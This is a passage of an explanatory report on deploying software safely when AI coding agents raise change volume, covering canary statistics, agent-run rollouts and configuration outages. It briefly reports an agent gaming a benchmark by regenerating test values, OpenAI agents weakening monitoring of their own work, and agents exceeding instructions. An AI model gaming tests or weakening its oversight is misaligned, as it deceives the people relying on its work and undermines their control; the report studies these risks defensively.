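| 1 | 576 | 5.8 | 11.4 | 66% |
| 8 | 72 | 5.6 | 1.3 | 19% |
| 24 | 24 | 5.1 | 0.4 | 7% |

If each change gets its own canary, an alarm identifies the change without bisecting, but two in three alarms are false. Google warns that operators can respond to a noisy canary process by disabling it. With 24 changes per canary, almost every alarm is real, but bisecting to find the change that caused it takes four or five more canaries.

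A false alarm can also lead bisection to the wrong change. If a batch of eight has no fault, the versions with the first four, six and seven changes will probably all pass, so the eighth will be identified as faulty only because it came last. The team can reduce this risk by repeating the failed canary before searching. If false alarms are independent, only 1 healthy batch in 2,500 will fail twice in a row. Repetition requires an extra canary for each failure, and it doesn't help if the cause is systematic, such as a badly chosen threshold.

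Stripe's deployments show how hard it is to interpret a count of failures. According to paddo, Stripe deployed its payments APIs, which other companies' programs use to take payments, 5,978 times in a year. It automatically rolled back 1,100 of those deployments, or 18 percent, because they failed their checks, while reliability stayed above 99.999 percent. In March 2023, Stripe's home page, *Financial infrastructure for the internet*, gave an average of 16 production API deployments a day. That is about 5,840 a year, which makes paddo's deployment count plausible. The rollback count comes only from paddo.

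If the figures are right, failed deployments did little damage to availability. A reliability of 99.999 percent allows the equivalent of about 315 seconds of complete outage a year. Even if the rolled-back deployments accounted for all of it, each would have caused less than 0.3 seconds on average. Stripe was also releasing slowly enough to judge each version with some care, since 16 deployments a day leave an average of 90 minutes for each.

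The figures don't show how reliable Stripe's changes were. As paddo points out, the company has not said how many rollbacks were false alarms. It is also unclear how many changes each deployment contained, whether one bad change could cause several rollbacks as engineers retried it, and how many faults passed the checks. If no rollback was a false alarm, an 18 percent failure rate could be a normal result of batching, with 20 changes in each deployment and 1 percent of changes bad. The same rate would be alarming if each deployment contained only one change, because 18 percent of changes would then be bad.

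### Change volume at Spotify and Vercel

Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* (2026) reports that the company's engineers were opening pull requests 76 percent more often and wrote the vast majority of them with an AI agent. ZenML's *LLMOps database* (2026), a collection of case studies on companies' use of language models, puts the AI-written share at 73 percent and Spotify's deployments at 4,500 a day. By October 2026, InfoQ was reporting that Spotify's monthly merged changes had more than doubled.

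Much of Spotify's automation predates coding agents. Its Fleet Management system makes similar changes to hundreds or thousands of programs, for example to update a shared library. Spotify has merged more than 2.5 million of these maintenance changes, most without any person involved. Sozai's *Coding is no longer the constraint*, a transcript of a Spotify talk, puts the current pace at thousands a day. The original system used fixed scripts, which failed on complicated edits, so Spotify added an agent, Honk, that can handle them. A recent migration of the company's backend services to a new version of Java took three days. Such work used to occupy hundreds of teams for weeks or months.

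In 2026 an automated upgrade of a dependency, outside software that a program relies on, passed Spotify's checks but then failed in production and affected users. Singer does not say how many services received the upgrade or why the checks missed the fault. In response, Spotify is strengthening its safeguards, expanding its capacity to roll back changes, and scheduling automated changes for the working hours of the teams that own the affected services.

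The last measure takes into account whether anybody is available to deal with a failure, a limit that the canary arithmetic leaves out. It also concentrates the changes into less time. Five eight-hour working days cover 40 of the week's 168 hours, so a service that receives the same number of automated changes will receive them about four times as often during those hours.

Running a canary on each service isn't enough to control the risk of a fleet-wide change. Suppose an upgrade reaches 3,000 services at a steady pace over three days, and it has a fault that takes six hours to show. By then 250 services have the faulty version, even if each one ran a small canary first. The operator needs to stage the rollout across services as well as within them, and pause after the first few services.

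On the other hand, an operator can pool the canary results of identical changes. If a service normally has one failed request during a canary, a second failure is almost no evidence of a problem. But if the same upgrade goes to 40 such services and they have 80 failures in total instead of the expected 40, that is more than six standard deviations above normal. Few teams can do this with ordinary changes, because each change is different.

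Singer attributes Spotify's problems to the pace of building and releasing software, not to the quality of AI-written code. He argues that the company's systems for measuring and maintaining quality need to keep up with that pace, and he describes slow regressions in the mobile app as another result of it. This fits the evidence that individual agent-authored changes often fail no more than people's. But it is Spotify's own assessment, and the company sells Honk and Fleet Management's underlying software to other companies.

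Vercel's figures suggest even faster growth, though they call for more caution. Vercel reported in *Agentic Infrastructure* that weekly deployments had doubled in three months and that coding agents started over 30 percent of them. In June 2026 it said that the agents' share had risen from less than 3 percent to more than half in six months. Vercel (2026) later reported that agent-triggered deployments had grown 28-fold in a year.

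Vercel's figures show that agents now start most deployments on its platform, but they can't be used to estimate how many more releases need judging. As paddo notes, the company's total of about six million deployments a day includes previews, and agents create many of them. A preview is a temporary copy of a website that lets a developer look at a proposed change. Ordinary users never see it, so it needs no canary.

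### Many small services

Each service can run only one canary at a time, but a company with many services can run many canaries at once. Spotify has nearly 3,000 production services and makes 4,500 deployments a day, or about 1.5 per service, which leaves plenty of time for an hourly canary on most of them. Stripe's job advertisement *Staff Software Engineer, Deployment Platform* mentions thousands of deployments a day across hundreds of services, or perhaps ten per service.

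A few services can change far more often than the average. Intercom's *The safety of speed* reports that the customer-service software company ships code 180 times a day. It most often deploys its core application, a single large program that runs in three regions with separate release pipelines. If most of those releases go to that program, a new version starts rolling out about every eight minutes, and an hour-long canary for each would overlap with about seven others. Intercom's three layers of defence are an automated pipeline, engineers' ownership of what they ship, and recovery from unavoidable failures.

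Smaller services may also have too little traffic. One with a hundredth of the shop's traffic would need six days to collect 10,000 requests in a 5 percent canary. Dividing a program into services allows more canaries, but each may provide less evidence about whether a change is safe.

The services are also not fully separate. If each of Spotify's 4,500 daily deployments had a one-hour canary, about 190 would be running at any moment. A network fault could make many of them fail together, and the operator would need a way to recognise the common cause before rolling them all back. When a release harms another team's service, the engineers who see the errors may have to consider dozens of recent releases. Records of which services call each other shorten the list, but they can miss services that are connected only through a shared database.

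Parallel canaries work well for companies whose changes are spread across many services with enough traffic, but they help less when everyone edits a single large codebase.

### Smaller changes

Agents can readily split their work, so a team could ask them to keep every change small. Google recommends small, self-contained releases because they are easier to roll back. A small change is also easier for a person to read, and reverting it removes less.

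Small changes do not by themselves make canaries faster. Suppose the team has its agents split each change into three, and each part is a third as likely to be bad. An hourly batch now contains 24 changes instead of 8, but the code is the same and the batch still fails 7.7 percent of the time. Bisection takes four or five canaries instead of three, but it locates the fault more precisely because it ends at a change a third of the size.

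Splitting the work has a larger advantage if it also makes faults easier to notice before the merge, because fewer bad changes then reach the canary. But agents may be making changes larger. In Faros's records of engineering teams, the average pull request grew by half, measured in lines of code, as AI adoption rose. A team that wants small changes will probably have to enforce a size limit.

### Longer bake times for riskier changes

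A team can also give each change a risk score, let low-risk changes through after a short canary, and keep long bake times for high-risk ones. Google suggests a similar approach for whole services, setting a canary's size and length from past failure rates instead of the worst imaginable case.

Some companies already sort changes this way before the merge. At a Vercel conference, Arthur Viegers of Cursor, which makes a coding tool, said that Shopify and Amplitude automatically review and merge 60 to 70 percent of their low-risk pull requests, but a person still reviews even a two-line change to authentication. At the same event, André Balleyguier of Anthropic proposed judging an agent's action by how easily someone can reverse it and how much it could affect. Both tests would also work for choosing a bake time.

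Suppose a good score marks as risky one in eight changes in the earlier example of a service with 576 merges a day, and these 72 changes include three-quarters of the bad ones. The team spends half the day on hour-long canaries of the risky changes, in 12 batches of 6, and the other half on 20-minute canaries of the remaining 504, in 36 batches of 14. About five batches still fail each day, but most are now small. The number of good changes delayed falls from 118 to about 36, and bisection time falls from 24 hours to about 12.

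This is a large improvement, but the service still lacks 12 spare hours for the searches. The low-risk group also contains one or two bad changes a day, and these now get a 20-minute canary that misses faults an hour-long canary might catch.

The score itself may be wrong. Small edits can be risky, as Amazon's example of changing a single timing value shows. Routine maintenance is also likely to be scored too low. Many teams would class a dependency upgrade like Spotify's faulty one as low-risk, and in the study by Ferdous and colleagues, agents made potential breaking changes more often in routine maintenance than in any other kind of work. A score based on the type of task could therefore give some of the agents' riskiest work the shortest canaries.

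A team can measure this error by sending a random sample of low-risk changes through the full bake time. In the example above, a 5 percent sample would be about 25 changes a day and would include a bad change about every two weeks. This would take few resources, but the team would need months to tell whether the score was getting worse.

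## AI agents that run the rollout themselves

Release controls require people to put each change behind a flag, choose the measurements, read the canary's results and find out why a release failed. If agents increase the number of changes, this work increases too, so several companies now give some of it to agents. The decision to advance or stop a rollout can then be made by a fixed rule, by a person with advice from an agent, or by an agent acting within set limits.

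### A fixed rule decides

LaunchDarkly's *Stories from the Factory Floor* (2026) describes a rollback at the company, which sells feature flags. An engineer was replacing an old interface in the last part of the website that used it. The same change had gone well everywhere else, but customers use that part constantly, so the engineer put this one behind a flag. The release system started a staged rollout and reversed it after 13 of 243 users with the new code had seen errors, against none of 250 in the control group. If the change had made no difference, the chance of all 13 falling in the group with the new code would be about 1 in 12,000.

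The statistical rule made this decision without a language model. Afterwards the engineer gave a picture of the results to Claude, Anthropic's model, which then searched the error records for the cause. The new interface had a permission check that wrongly refused some customers. A reviewer reading the change would probably have missed this, because the faulty check was in code outside the change.

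This is one success, chosen by a vendor, and it depended on the engineer's decision to add a flag. LaunchDarkly has since built internal tools that add the flag, start the monitored release and remove the flag later. AWS describes a workflow that goes further, though it doesn't present it as a field result. Its DevOps Agent proposes an improvement, writes it behind a flag and tests it in an experiment on 10 percent of traffic. The release then goes to 20 and 40 percent, with automatic rollback.

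This preparation is probably the safest work to give to agents, since an unnecessary flag or measurement usually does little harm. Some of it doesn't need AI. The gaming platform Roblox (2025) used a shared framework to give more than 1,500 services standard alerts for response time, traffic, errors and overload, without writing code for each. Agents are more useful when the measurement is specific to a feature, such as the share of customers who manage to save an address. They can also watch every canary for as long as it runs, which people can't do when dozens run at once.

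### An agent advises

Sanchez's *Self-Healing Rollouts* presents an open-source prototype that adds agents to Argo Rollouts, a tool for running canaries. An agent reads the logs of the canary and the old version and returns a score. In a configuration shown in slides on Speaker Deck, Argo Rollouts gets a score every ten seconds and accepts the canary only if the score is above 0.50. If the canary fails, Argo Rollouts rolls it back and a coding agent proposes a fix, which a person reviews before release.

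The agent therefore only advises on the repair, but its score largely determines whether the change is rolled back. The threshold is fixed at 0.50, but a language model may score the same logs differently from one run to the next. An hour-long canary also gets 360 scores, and the guarantees of a sequential test don't cover a language model's scores. The configuration includes an instruction to ignore aesthetic changes, which might lead an agent to overlook a missing "save" button. Sanchez reports much faster repairs but gives no figure.

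At LaunchDarkly, three agents handle the work from an alert to an open pull request without routine human help. How much operators should trust such agents depends on how often they find the right cause and fix.

In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested this on three sample applications, including an online shop and a train-ticket service. They introduced about sixty faults in an hour, some of them through code changes that had passed their unit tests. About six faults were active at a time, and each lasted four to twelve minutes. Every two minutes an agent received the alerts so far and could read logs and code, roll back, change flags or write a patch. It earned a third of the credit for linking alerts to a fault, a third for also naming the cause and a third for repairing the fault in time.

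The best of ten methods, which used fixed rules to group the alerts and a language model to diagnose them, scored 41.3 out of 100. A program with fixed rules and no language model came second, with 33.5. The best method found the cause of 49 percent of faults, but no method repaired more than 2.4 percent before the faults ended. In one run, Claude Code identified a service that needed only a rollback. Before rolling it back, Claude Code made two useless configuration changes and attempted a patch that the safety rules rejected, so the rollback came too late. Hilton's advice to roll back first and investigate afterwards would have helped.

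Tian and colleagues used two cheaper models and spent less than $8 per run, so the best models of late 2026 would presumably do better. They also made the hour busier than a normal one. On an earlier benchmark with one fault at a time, leading agents repaired up to 78.5 percent of the faults. A canary is also an easier case, because the new version is the obvious place to look for the fault and the old one is still available.

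Overlapping faults matter more for a team with many releases. A simple agent fully handled 16.7 percent of faults in runs with five faults, 6.7 percent with ten and none with sixty. The short runs also differed in other ways, so the extra faults may explain only part of the decline. But an agent that diagnoses one failed canary well may still do badly when several fail at once.

### An agent decides within limits

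*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed teams that run agents and found that they deliberately limit what the agents may do alone. Baqar, Naqvi and Khanda (2025), in *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines*, propose limits for releases in particular. An agent starts with no power to act and earns more:

| Tier | What the agent may do | Requirement for the next tier |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Recommend | 85% accuracy over 30 recommendations |
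| T1 | Act after a person approves | 90% agreement with the approvers over 50 actions |
| T2 | Act alone within narrow bounds, such as rolling back a canary with at most 20% of traffic | 95% success and no rule violations over 100 deployments |
| T3 | Advance releases and adjust flags alone, under continuous audit and with a kill switch | None |

A separate program, the policy engine, checks every proposed action against written rules. For example, it blocks a release with a critical security flaw, whatever the agent recommends. If the agent's stated confidence is below 0.8, a person has to approve the action.

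The last requirement in the table may be too easy to meet. If 4 percent of deployments are bad, an agent that approves everything will succeed in about 96 of 100 and qualify for the top tier. A team should separately measure how many bad releases the agent stops. Baqar and colleagues also suggest replaying at least 100 past incidents, which would be a much better test of whether the agent catches bad releases.

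More seriously, their sample code checks the agent's confidence before it checks the hard limits. If the agent is unsure, the code waits for a person instead of rolling back, even when the canary has already broken a hard limit. Checking the limits first would solve this.

Baqar and colleagues describe the results for their proposed design as "production-like but anonymized/simulated", so they aren't evidence of how the system would perform in production. The results are also inconsistent, because the change failure rate falls from 8.5 to 5.9 percent in the table but from 9.8 to 6.1 percent in the text.

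Roblox has a working system, which Swerdlow, one of its engineering directors, describes in the talk *Prompt to Prod*. The company set out to turn written requests into production changes with no human step. It began with experiments on its homepage, because an experiment can be limited to a small group of users. Creating an experiment had taken several weeks and involved people at 18 points. Roblox needed four weeks to make its internal tools usable by agents.

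The company then found that these changes lacked basic safeguards, including automatic rollback, automatic reverts and good test coverage. Roblox already had automated canary analysis, which it credits with stopping hundreds of bugs in its first six months, but the analysis had not protected this route to production. Swerdlow says most of the hard work was on ordinary infrastructure, not AI. Roblox also had to drop its rule that a person must review every change and its ban on deployments at certain hours.

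The main limit is on which changes may take this route. Swerdlow says they are a small subset of production changes, mostly homepage changes and experiments, though Roblox is automating eight or nine other kinds of work. The company also uses a language model to identify pull requests that are low-risk enough to merge automatically, and Swerdlow says its assessments are pretty good but not always right.

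Roblox has shown that agents can take some changes all the way to users, but its measured results cover output and review, not how often those changes fail. The median number of features per engineer rose 22 percent in about six months, based on a language model's classification of pull requests. Authors adopted almost 70 percent of the review agent's suggestions, compared with 55 percent of those from people, but these rates count a suggestion to rename a variable the same as one that prevents an outage. When an audience member asked whether shipping changes without people had caused trouble, Swerdlow described the safeguards and gave no failure rate.

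### One misunderstanding, several checks

The main objection to such systems is that one model may write the change, its tests, its measurements and its stopping rule. If it misunderstands the task, it may make the same mistake in all four.

Suppose the online shop asks an agent to block orders to addresses that couriers can't deliver to. The agent assumes that every deliverable address has a house number, although some rural houses have only a name. It writes code that rejects addresses without a number, and a test that confirms this. For the canary, it measures the share of requests that end without a server error and sets the change to roll back if that share falls. Customers whose houses have only a name can't order, but they see a rejection message rather than a server error, so the share stays normal. The test also passes, and the change reaches everyone.

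Shared mistakes can have a large effect even if each check looks good on its own. If three checks each miss 200 of 1,000 misunderstood changes, all three miss only 8 changes when their misses are independent (1,000 × 0.2³), but 200 when they all miss the same ones.

Now suppose the author's misunderstanding causes all three checks to miss the same 100 cases, and each check independently misses one in nine of the other 900. Each check still misses 200 cases in total, but about 101 now get past all three, compared with 8 if the checks were fully independent. A fourth independent check would cut those 8 to fewer than 2, but a fourth check with the same misunderstanding would catch only about one of the 101.

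Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Reality Is the Final Verifier* that adding more reviewing agents can't remove the risk if all of them work from the same incomplete requirements and the same picture of the production environment. In one of their examples, an agent had to speed up a program that stores values and returns them on request. The agent's version achieved a sixfold gain and passed every correctness test without storing anything. The test values were predictable, so the program regenerated them.

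Real users store unpredictable values, so that program would fail in a canary. This is a strong argument for release controls when agents review changes, since customers don't share the model's assumptions. But the canary helps only if some measurement records the failure, and in the shop the agent chose a measurement that couldn't record it.

### Separating the author from the stopping rule

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends that, when agents modify themselves, the operator set the canary's criteria and decide who has the authority to stop it before the rollout begins. The new version may not change itself during the canary, because the operator would then be watching a different version from the one that passed the earlier checks. For ordinary software, this would mean that an agent can't loosen a threshold after seeing bad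 results, and that a patch starts a new canary. Setting the criteria in advance would not help the shop, because its rule was wrong from the start.

Measurements that another team owns would help there. Suppose the payments team tracks how many customers who start a checkout complete an order, normally 80 percent. If 2 percent of customers have no house number and so cannot complete an order, the share falls to 78.4 percent in the canary. The team needs about 5,600 canary checkouts before that fall is three standard deviations from normal. This is slower than detecting a crash, but it works even if nobody thought of houses that have names instead of numbers. A wholly new feature may have no such measurement yet, so somebody who knows its purpose has to define one.

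A team can also use a separate model to judge an agent's changes. *Background Coding Agents* describes how Spotify checks its coding agent's work before the merge. The agent can run the checks but isn't told what they do, which makes it harder to write code just to satisfy them. A language model then compares the change with the original request. Over thousands of sessions, this model rejected about a quarter of the changes, most often because the agent had gone beyond its instructions. The agent corrected itself in half of the rejected cases.

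Spotify had not evaluated the judge, so it may have rejected good changes, and nobody knows how many bad ones it passed. A judge that reads the request can notice when an agent ignores it, but not necessarily when the request leaves something out. Using another company's model as the judge reduces the overlap between the faults that author and judge miss, though both models may have learned the same assumption about addresses. A team can measure this overlap by testing both models on deliberately faulty changes. If each misses 20 percent of the faults and both miss the same 15 percent, instead of the 4 percent expected from independent checks, the second model adds little.

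Roblox gives its review agent knowledge from outside the model. Roblox extracts rules from people's comments on about 700,000 past pull requests, and according to Roblox (2026), experts decide which to adopt. But the coding agents use the same rules, so an error or omission in them can affect both kinds of agent.

The strictest separation is a rollback rule that the change's author cannot edit and that always produces the same decision from the same measurements. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring of their work, according to ABC News. Withholding the access needed to change the monitoring therefore protects it better than a written instruction to leave it alone.

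*Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) applies this idea to repairs. Its prototype lets agents request only certain recovery actions. The prototype caused no harm in tests with five kinds of fault on two sample applications. An earlier system, STRATUS, lets agents act more freely but saves the state of the system so that it can undo a bad repair and try again.

Stopping rules still have to change as services change, and agents can usefully propose new thresholds. The team can require a person to approve changes to those thresholds even if it lets other changes merge without review. People who can't read 576 changes a day may still have time to review the few that alter a stopping rule.

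## Configuration and data changes that skip gradual rollout

A rollback rule protects users only from changes that go through gradual rollout, as new versions of a program usually do. But a program's behaviour also depends on its settings, database permissions and files that other programs generate for it, and changes to these often reach every machine within seconds.

### Why configuration travels faster than code

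To install new code, an operator copies a package to each machine and restarts the program, so it is natural to update a few machines at a time. But a running program can read a new setting without restarting. The operator changes one value in a central store, and a distribution system copies it everywhere. According to InfoQ, large operators treat configuration less as a file applied at deploy time and more as something their systems continuously check and apply.

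Cloudflare, whose network carries and protects traffic for other companies' websites, rolled out software gradually but not configuration changes. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), new software went first to employees' traffic and then to growing shares of customers, starting with those on free plans. The system could automatically reverse a release at any stage. Configuration changes went through a component called Quicksilver, which delivered them to 90 percent of servers within seconds without any checks.

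Some changes are meant to spread fast. A customer under attack wants a new blocking rule to work everywhere immediately. A customer's usage limit also has to be the same worldwide, or a customer who has reached it in one region could keep using the service in another.

Fast delivery also makes repairs fast. *Managing Deployments in the Age of the Microservice* (Schaevitz, 2017), a talk by a Google engineer, gives typical recovery times of about a day for a change to software on users' devices, an hour for a server program and minutes for dynamic configuration, which a program reads while it runs. But a bad setting affects all users from the start, so the operator can limit the harm only by reversing it quickly. Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* describes a change to YouTube's caching settings that engineers were "pretty sure" was harmless. They sent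 it everywhere without a canary, and it crippled the site for 13 minutes.

A team that checks only code can miss a large share of outages. In Google's count of outage triggers, new program versions accounted for 37 percent and new configuration for 31 percent. Suppose canaries for new versions had prevented 90 percent of the outages those versions triggered, or about 33 of every 100 outages overall. Raising that rate to 99 percent would have prevented about 3 more, while a configuration canary that caught only half of the bad changes would have prevented about 15 more.

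### Google Cloud, June 2025

Google Cloud's outage of June 12, 2025 began with code that had already passed a staged rollout. Ventrata, a ticketing company whose checkout the outage disrupted, reproduces Google's incident report in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

The fault was in Service Control, the program that checks whether each request to Google Cloud has permission and is within the customer's quota. Each region runs its own copy with its own database of policies. Google copies new policies between these databases almost instantly.

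On May 29, Google added a new kind of quota check to Service Control and released it region by region. No region had trouble, because the new code ran only if a certain kind of policy existed, and none did yet. On June 12, at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, a policy change with some fields accidentally left blank entered the database and reached every region within seconds. The new code tried to use a missing value and didn't handle the error, so Service Control crashed, restarted, read the same policy and crashed again.

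Google had therefore staged the code change but not the policy change, and the two together caused the outage. The code had no effect for two weeks, until the policy change triggered it everywhere at once.

Google's engineers were investigating within 2 minutes and found the cause within 10. The code had come with a "red button", a kill switch for this type of policy. Engineers had it ready about 25 minutes after the incident began and had applied it everywhere within 40. Most regions then began to recover. One of the largest took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover fully, because the restarting copies of Service Control all read from the same database at once and overloaded it. Google didn't post its first public notice for about an hour because its status page had also gone down.

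The regional rollout and the red button both worked as designed. But the new code had no error handling or feature flag, and Google did not roll out policy data in stages. Google wrote in its report that a flag would have let it catch the fault in a test environment. That is true only if someone had also tested a policy with blank fields there. If Google had turned the flag on region by region before any such policy existed, the fault would have gone unnoticed, as it did during the code rollout.

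Google's promise to stage the data is more convincing. It said it would review every system that uses globally copied data and roll that data out in stages, leaving time to detect problems, even where the business wants it everywhere immediately. It also promised to put all changes to critical programs behind flags that are off by default, and to redesign Service Control so that it keeps serving requests if one of its checks fails.

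### Cloudflare, November 2025

Cloudflare gradually rolled out the change that started its outage on November 18, 2025. The company's Bot Management product uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a program instead of a person. The model needs a file listing the traits it considers, called features. Cloudflare generated a new file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network, because attackers change their tactics quickly.

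Cloudflare (2025) traces the failure to a change engineers made to database permissions at 11:05 UTC. The change let users see the details of some underlying tables they could already access indirectly. The query that built the feature file selected every column from any table with a certain name, without specifying which part of the database to search. After the change, it also returned the copies in the underlying tables, which filled the file with duplicates.

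The proxy, the program that handles all incoming requests, reserved memory for at most 200 features, well above the 60 or so that the model used. Cloudflare says the file doubled, but it must have more than tripled to exceed the limit. The proxy's code could not handle a file that was too long, so the proxy crashed and visitors to customers' websites saw error pages.

Engineers were updating the database one part at a time. The query ran every five minutes and produced a bad file if it ran on an updated part, or a good one if it ran on an old part. If they had updated a third of the database, about a third of the files would have been bad. Each bad file still went to the entire network, so the gradual rollout affected how often the network failed but not how much of it failed. A canary on the database would probably have passed, because the database was working correctly.

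The gradual change also made the fault harder to find. The network failed, recovered and failed again, which is unusual for an internal error, and Cloudflare's engineers suspected an attack. By coincidence, the company's status page, which another company hosts, went down at the same time. An automated test had detected trouble at 11:31, but engineers did not stop the new files until 14:24. By 14:30 an older file was in place across the network and most traffic was flowing again.

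Cloudflare released its software in stages and limited the file's size. But it did not check the file before the proxy used it, had no way to fall back on the previous file, and did not deliver the file in stages. It first said it would treat files from its own systems as cautiously as customer input and add more kill switches. A month later, it decided to stage all configuration changes. It wrote that sending changes worldwide within seconds is useful in many cases but "rarely necessary".

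### Where this leaves agents' changes

Neither company attributed its outage to AI-written changes. But agents can change configuration as easily as application code, especially where a team keeps server settings and database permissions in the same repository as its code. Meta's podcast episode *Trust But Canary* (2026), with two of the company's configuration engineers, presents canaries and staged rollout for configuration as more necessary because AI makes developers faster.

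Suppose the online shop asks an agent to stop the errors that some customers see when they save an address. The agent rewrites part of the code, raises a time limit in a settings file and gives the program wider database permissions. The team merges all three edits together. The code goes to a canary, while the settings and permission changes take effect everywhere at once.

Comparing the canary with the control can't reveal a fault in settings or permissions that reach both at the same moment. If a longer time limit causes a queue to build up, response times rise in both, so only a fixed threshold for response times could stop the release. Rolling back the code would then leave the longer time limit in place, and the queue would keep growing.

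Some changes that agents make never go through a merge. In *SRE-Marathon*, for example, Claude Code changed configuration during a repair. An agent with that kind of access in production could cause an outage without writing any code.

A team can look for such gaps by listing every way production can change, including settings, flags, permissions, scheduled jobs and generated files. For each, it needs to know how long a change takes to reach every machine and what would stop it automatically. Generated files are the easiest to miss because new ones go out without anyone making or approving a change.

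### Staging and checking configuration

Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services*, which predates these outages, advises operators to roll out both configuration and programs in stages, except in emergencies. It also recommends that a program reject implausible input, raise an alarm and keep running on its previous configuration. It suggests checking whether a file is much smaller than the last version. Cloudflare's file was much larger, so the check must also catch large increases in size.

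Cloudflare adopted both measures. Its May 2026 update, *Code Orange*, describes Snapstone, a new system that packages a configuration change and releases it gradually, with health checks and automatic rollback. Before Snapstone, teams could stage configuration changes, but each had to build much of the machinery itself, and many didn't. Programs now keep the last good file if they can't read a new one. According to Cloudflare, the November file would today affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected the failure.

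The work took more than two quarters and was Cloudflare's top priority throughout. Even so, the company says only that "in most cases" its internal configuration changes no longer reach the network instantly.

Staging also makes data older. If Cloudflare sent its feature file through three stages of five minutes each, a file would be 15 minutes old when it reached everyone, and several files would always be rolling out at once. With one-minute stages, each file would reach everyone before the next one started. A minute is long enough to detect a crashing proxy on a busy network, but not a slight loss of accuracy in the bot scores.

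Keeping the old configuration can be dangerous too. If the new file removes a former employee's access, a program that rejects the file leaves that access in place. When no usable file exists, the operator must choose between "failing open", which lets requests through unchecked, and "failing closed", which refuses them. Failing open makes sense for bot scores, since the worst result is some unwanted traffic. But it would be a serious mistake for a check on who may read medical records. Cloudflare reviewed these choices case by case.

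A program may also accept a bad file. In November, some of Cloudflare's customers were still on an older version of the proxy. That version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked suspected bots turned away real visitors. A staged rollout that measured only server errors would have missed this. It also needed to measure something such as the share of requests that customers' rules blocked.

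Cloudflare also has AI reviewers check all its code against a set of internal rules. One rule forbids the programming shortcut that made the proxy crash. The company says the rules would have prevented both the November outage and a later one in December by catching the problems before merge. But the rules were written after those outages, so this is weak evidence that they will prevent the next one, which may involve an assumption that no rule covers yet.

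The move to safer configuration itself caused an outage on February 20, 2026. Some Cloudflare customers bring their own internet addresses, in blocks called prefixes, and Cloudflare tells the rest of the internet to send traffic for them to its network. Staff removed unwanted prefixes by hand, which Cloudflare considered risky, so its engineers wrote a task to automate this. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) explains that the task was supposed to request only the prefixes awaiting deletion, but it left a value in the request empty, received the full list and began deleting everything on it.

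An engineer stopped the task after 50 minutes, when it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 such prefixes. At that pace it would have removed them all in a little over three hours. The task worked through the list gradually, which limited the harm, but each deletion took effect across the network immediately, and no automatic check stopped the task. Restoring everything took until 23:03, more than four hours after the task stopped, partly because some customers had lost the settings that linked their addresses to Cloudflare's products. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) points out that a system meant to improve reliability had contributed to the incident.

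Cloudflare plans to add a circuit breaker that stops changes when they happen too fast or too broadly, such as a rapid series of withdrawals. A circuit breaker would also suit agents with access to production. If the shop normally deletes 10 customer accounts a day, a limit of 50 would stop a runaway clean-up job early, whether a person or an agent wrote it, even if nobody had foreseen the mistake.

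### The emergency path

Operators still need a way to act quickly. Google's *Configuration Design and Best Practices* notes that engineers mostly configure systems either during initial setup, when they have plenty of time, or in an emergency. A fast path for emergencies is risky because engineers use it under pressure and it skips the checks that would catch their mistakes.

Cloudflare's outage of December 5, 2025, less than three weeks after the November one, began as engineers were trying to protect customers from a serious vulnerability in React, a popular tool for building websites. This required the company's firewall to inspect a larger part of each request, and the engineers released that change gradually. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size. Since nobody needed the tool at the time, they turned it off using a kill switch sent through the system that updates every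 server within seconds.

Cloudflare (2025) reports that its engineers had used the kill switch many times and followed the standard procedure. But they had never used it on this type of rule, and doing so exposed a years-old bug. Websites that accounted for 28 percent of the company's web traffic returned errors for about 25 minutes. Once engineers identified the problem, they reversed the change in about a minute.

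The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* calls the change "seemingly innocent", which is probably why it went out so fast. The engineers rolled out the riskier-looking change in stages but sent this one everywhere, even though turning off the testing tool was not urgent like the vulnerability. Automated alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident three minutes after the change, so even a five-minute trial on a small share of servers would probably have stopped the change from going further.

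An operator can keep a short canary on the emergency path, perhaps a minute or two, and let people skip it only when every minute of delay does clear harm. Restoring a configuration that was running an hour ago is usually safer than applying a new one, so a team could let agents use the emergency path for rollbacks but not for new settings. Rollbacks aren't always safe, as Knight Capital found when it restored old code while a flag was still on.

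The fast path also has to work when other systems are down. During both of its 2025 outages, Cloudflare's security systems kept staff from some of the tools they needed for repairs. The company has since built backup access for 18 important services, and more than 200 people practised using it in April 2026. Wider access speeds up repairs, but it also gives more people, and any agents that work with their credentials, a way around the staged path. A team can record each use of the fast path and check afterwards whether the change was urgent. If many of the changes were not urgent, the ordinary path is probably too slow, and people or agents have started to avoid it.

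## Defects that appear only under rare conditions

Some faults would get through even if every change, including configuration, were rolled out gradually. Google Cloud's faulty code passed a staged rollout because nothing triggered it until two weeks later. Such a dormant defect is harmless in production until a particular condition occurs, so a canary can reveal it only if that condition occurs while the canary is running.

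### The chance of seeing a rare failure

If each request fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that a canary with *n* requests has at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a fault affects one request in a million, a canary of 100,000 requests has about a 9.5 percent chance of triggering it at least once. About nine times in ten, the team would release the fault to everyone without having seen it.

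To have a 95 percent chance of seeing this fault, the canary needs about 3 million requests. A 5 percent canary would take 18 days to collect them at the online shop from earlier, and less than an hour and a half at a service with a billion requests a day. The busier service would find the fault sooner, but the fault would also cause more failures there, 1,000 a day compared with about three at the shop.

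The formula can also show how much a clean canary proves. Suppose 100,000 requests produce no failures at all. The true failure rate could still be as high as the value of *p* at which a clean run this long would happen only 5 percent of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives roughly

p = 3/n,

which statisticians call the rule of three. With 95 percent confidence, the team can therefore say only that the failure rate is below 3 in 100,000, or about 1 in 33,000. At a billion requests a day, that rate would mean 30,000 failures a day.

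At the shop it would mean 100 failures a day, or 3,000 a month, which is 3 percent of the error budget. That may be acceptable for error pages, but not for double charges.

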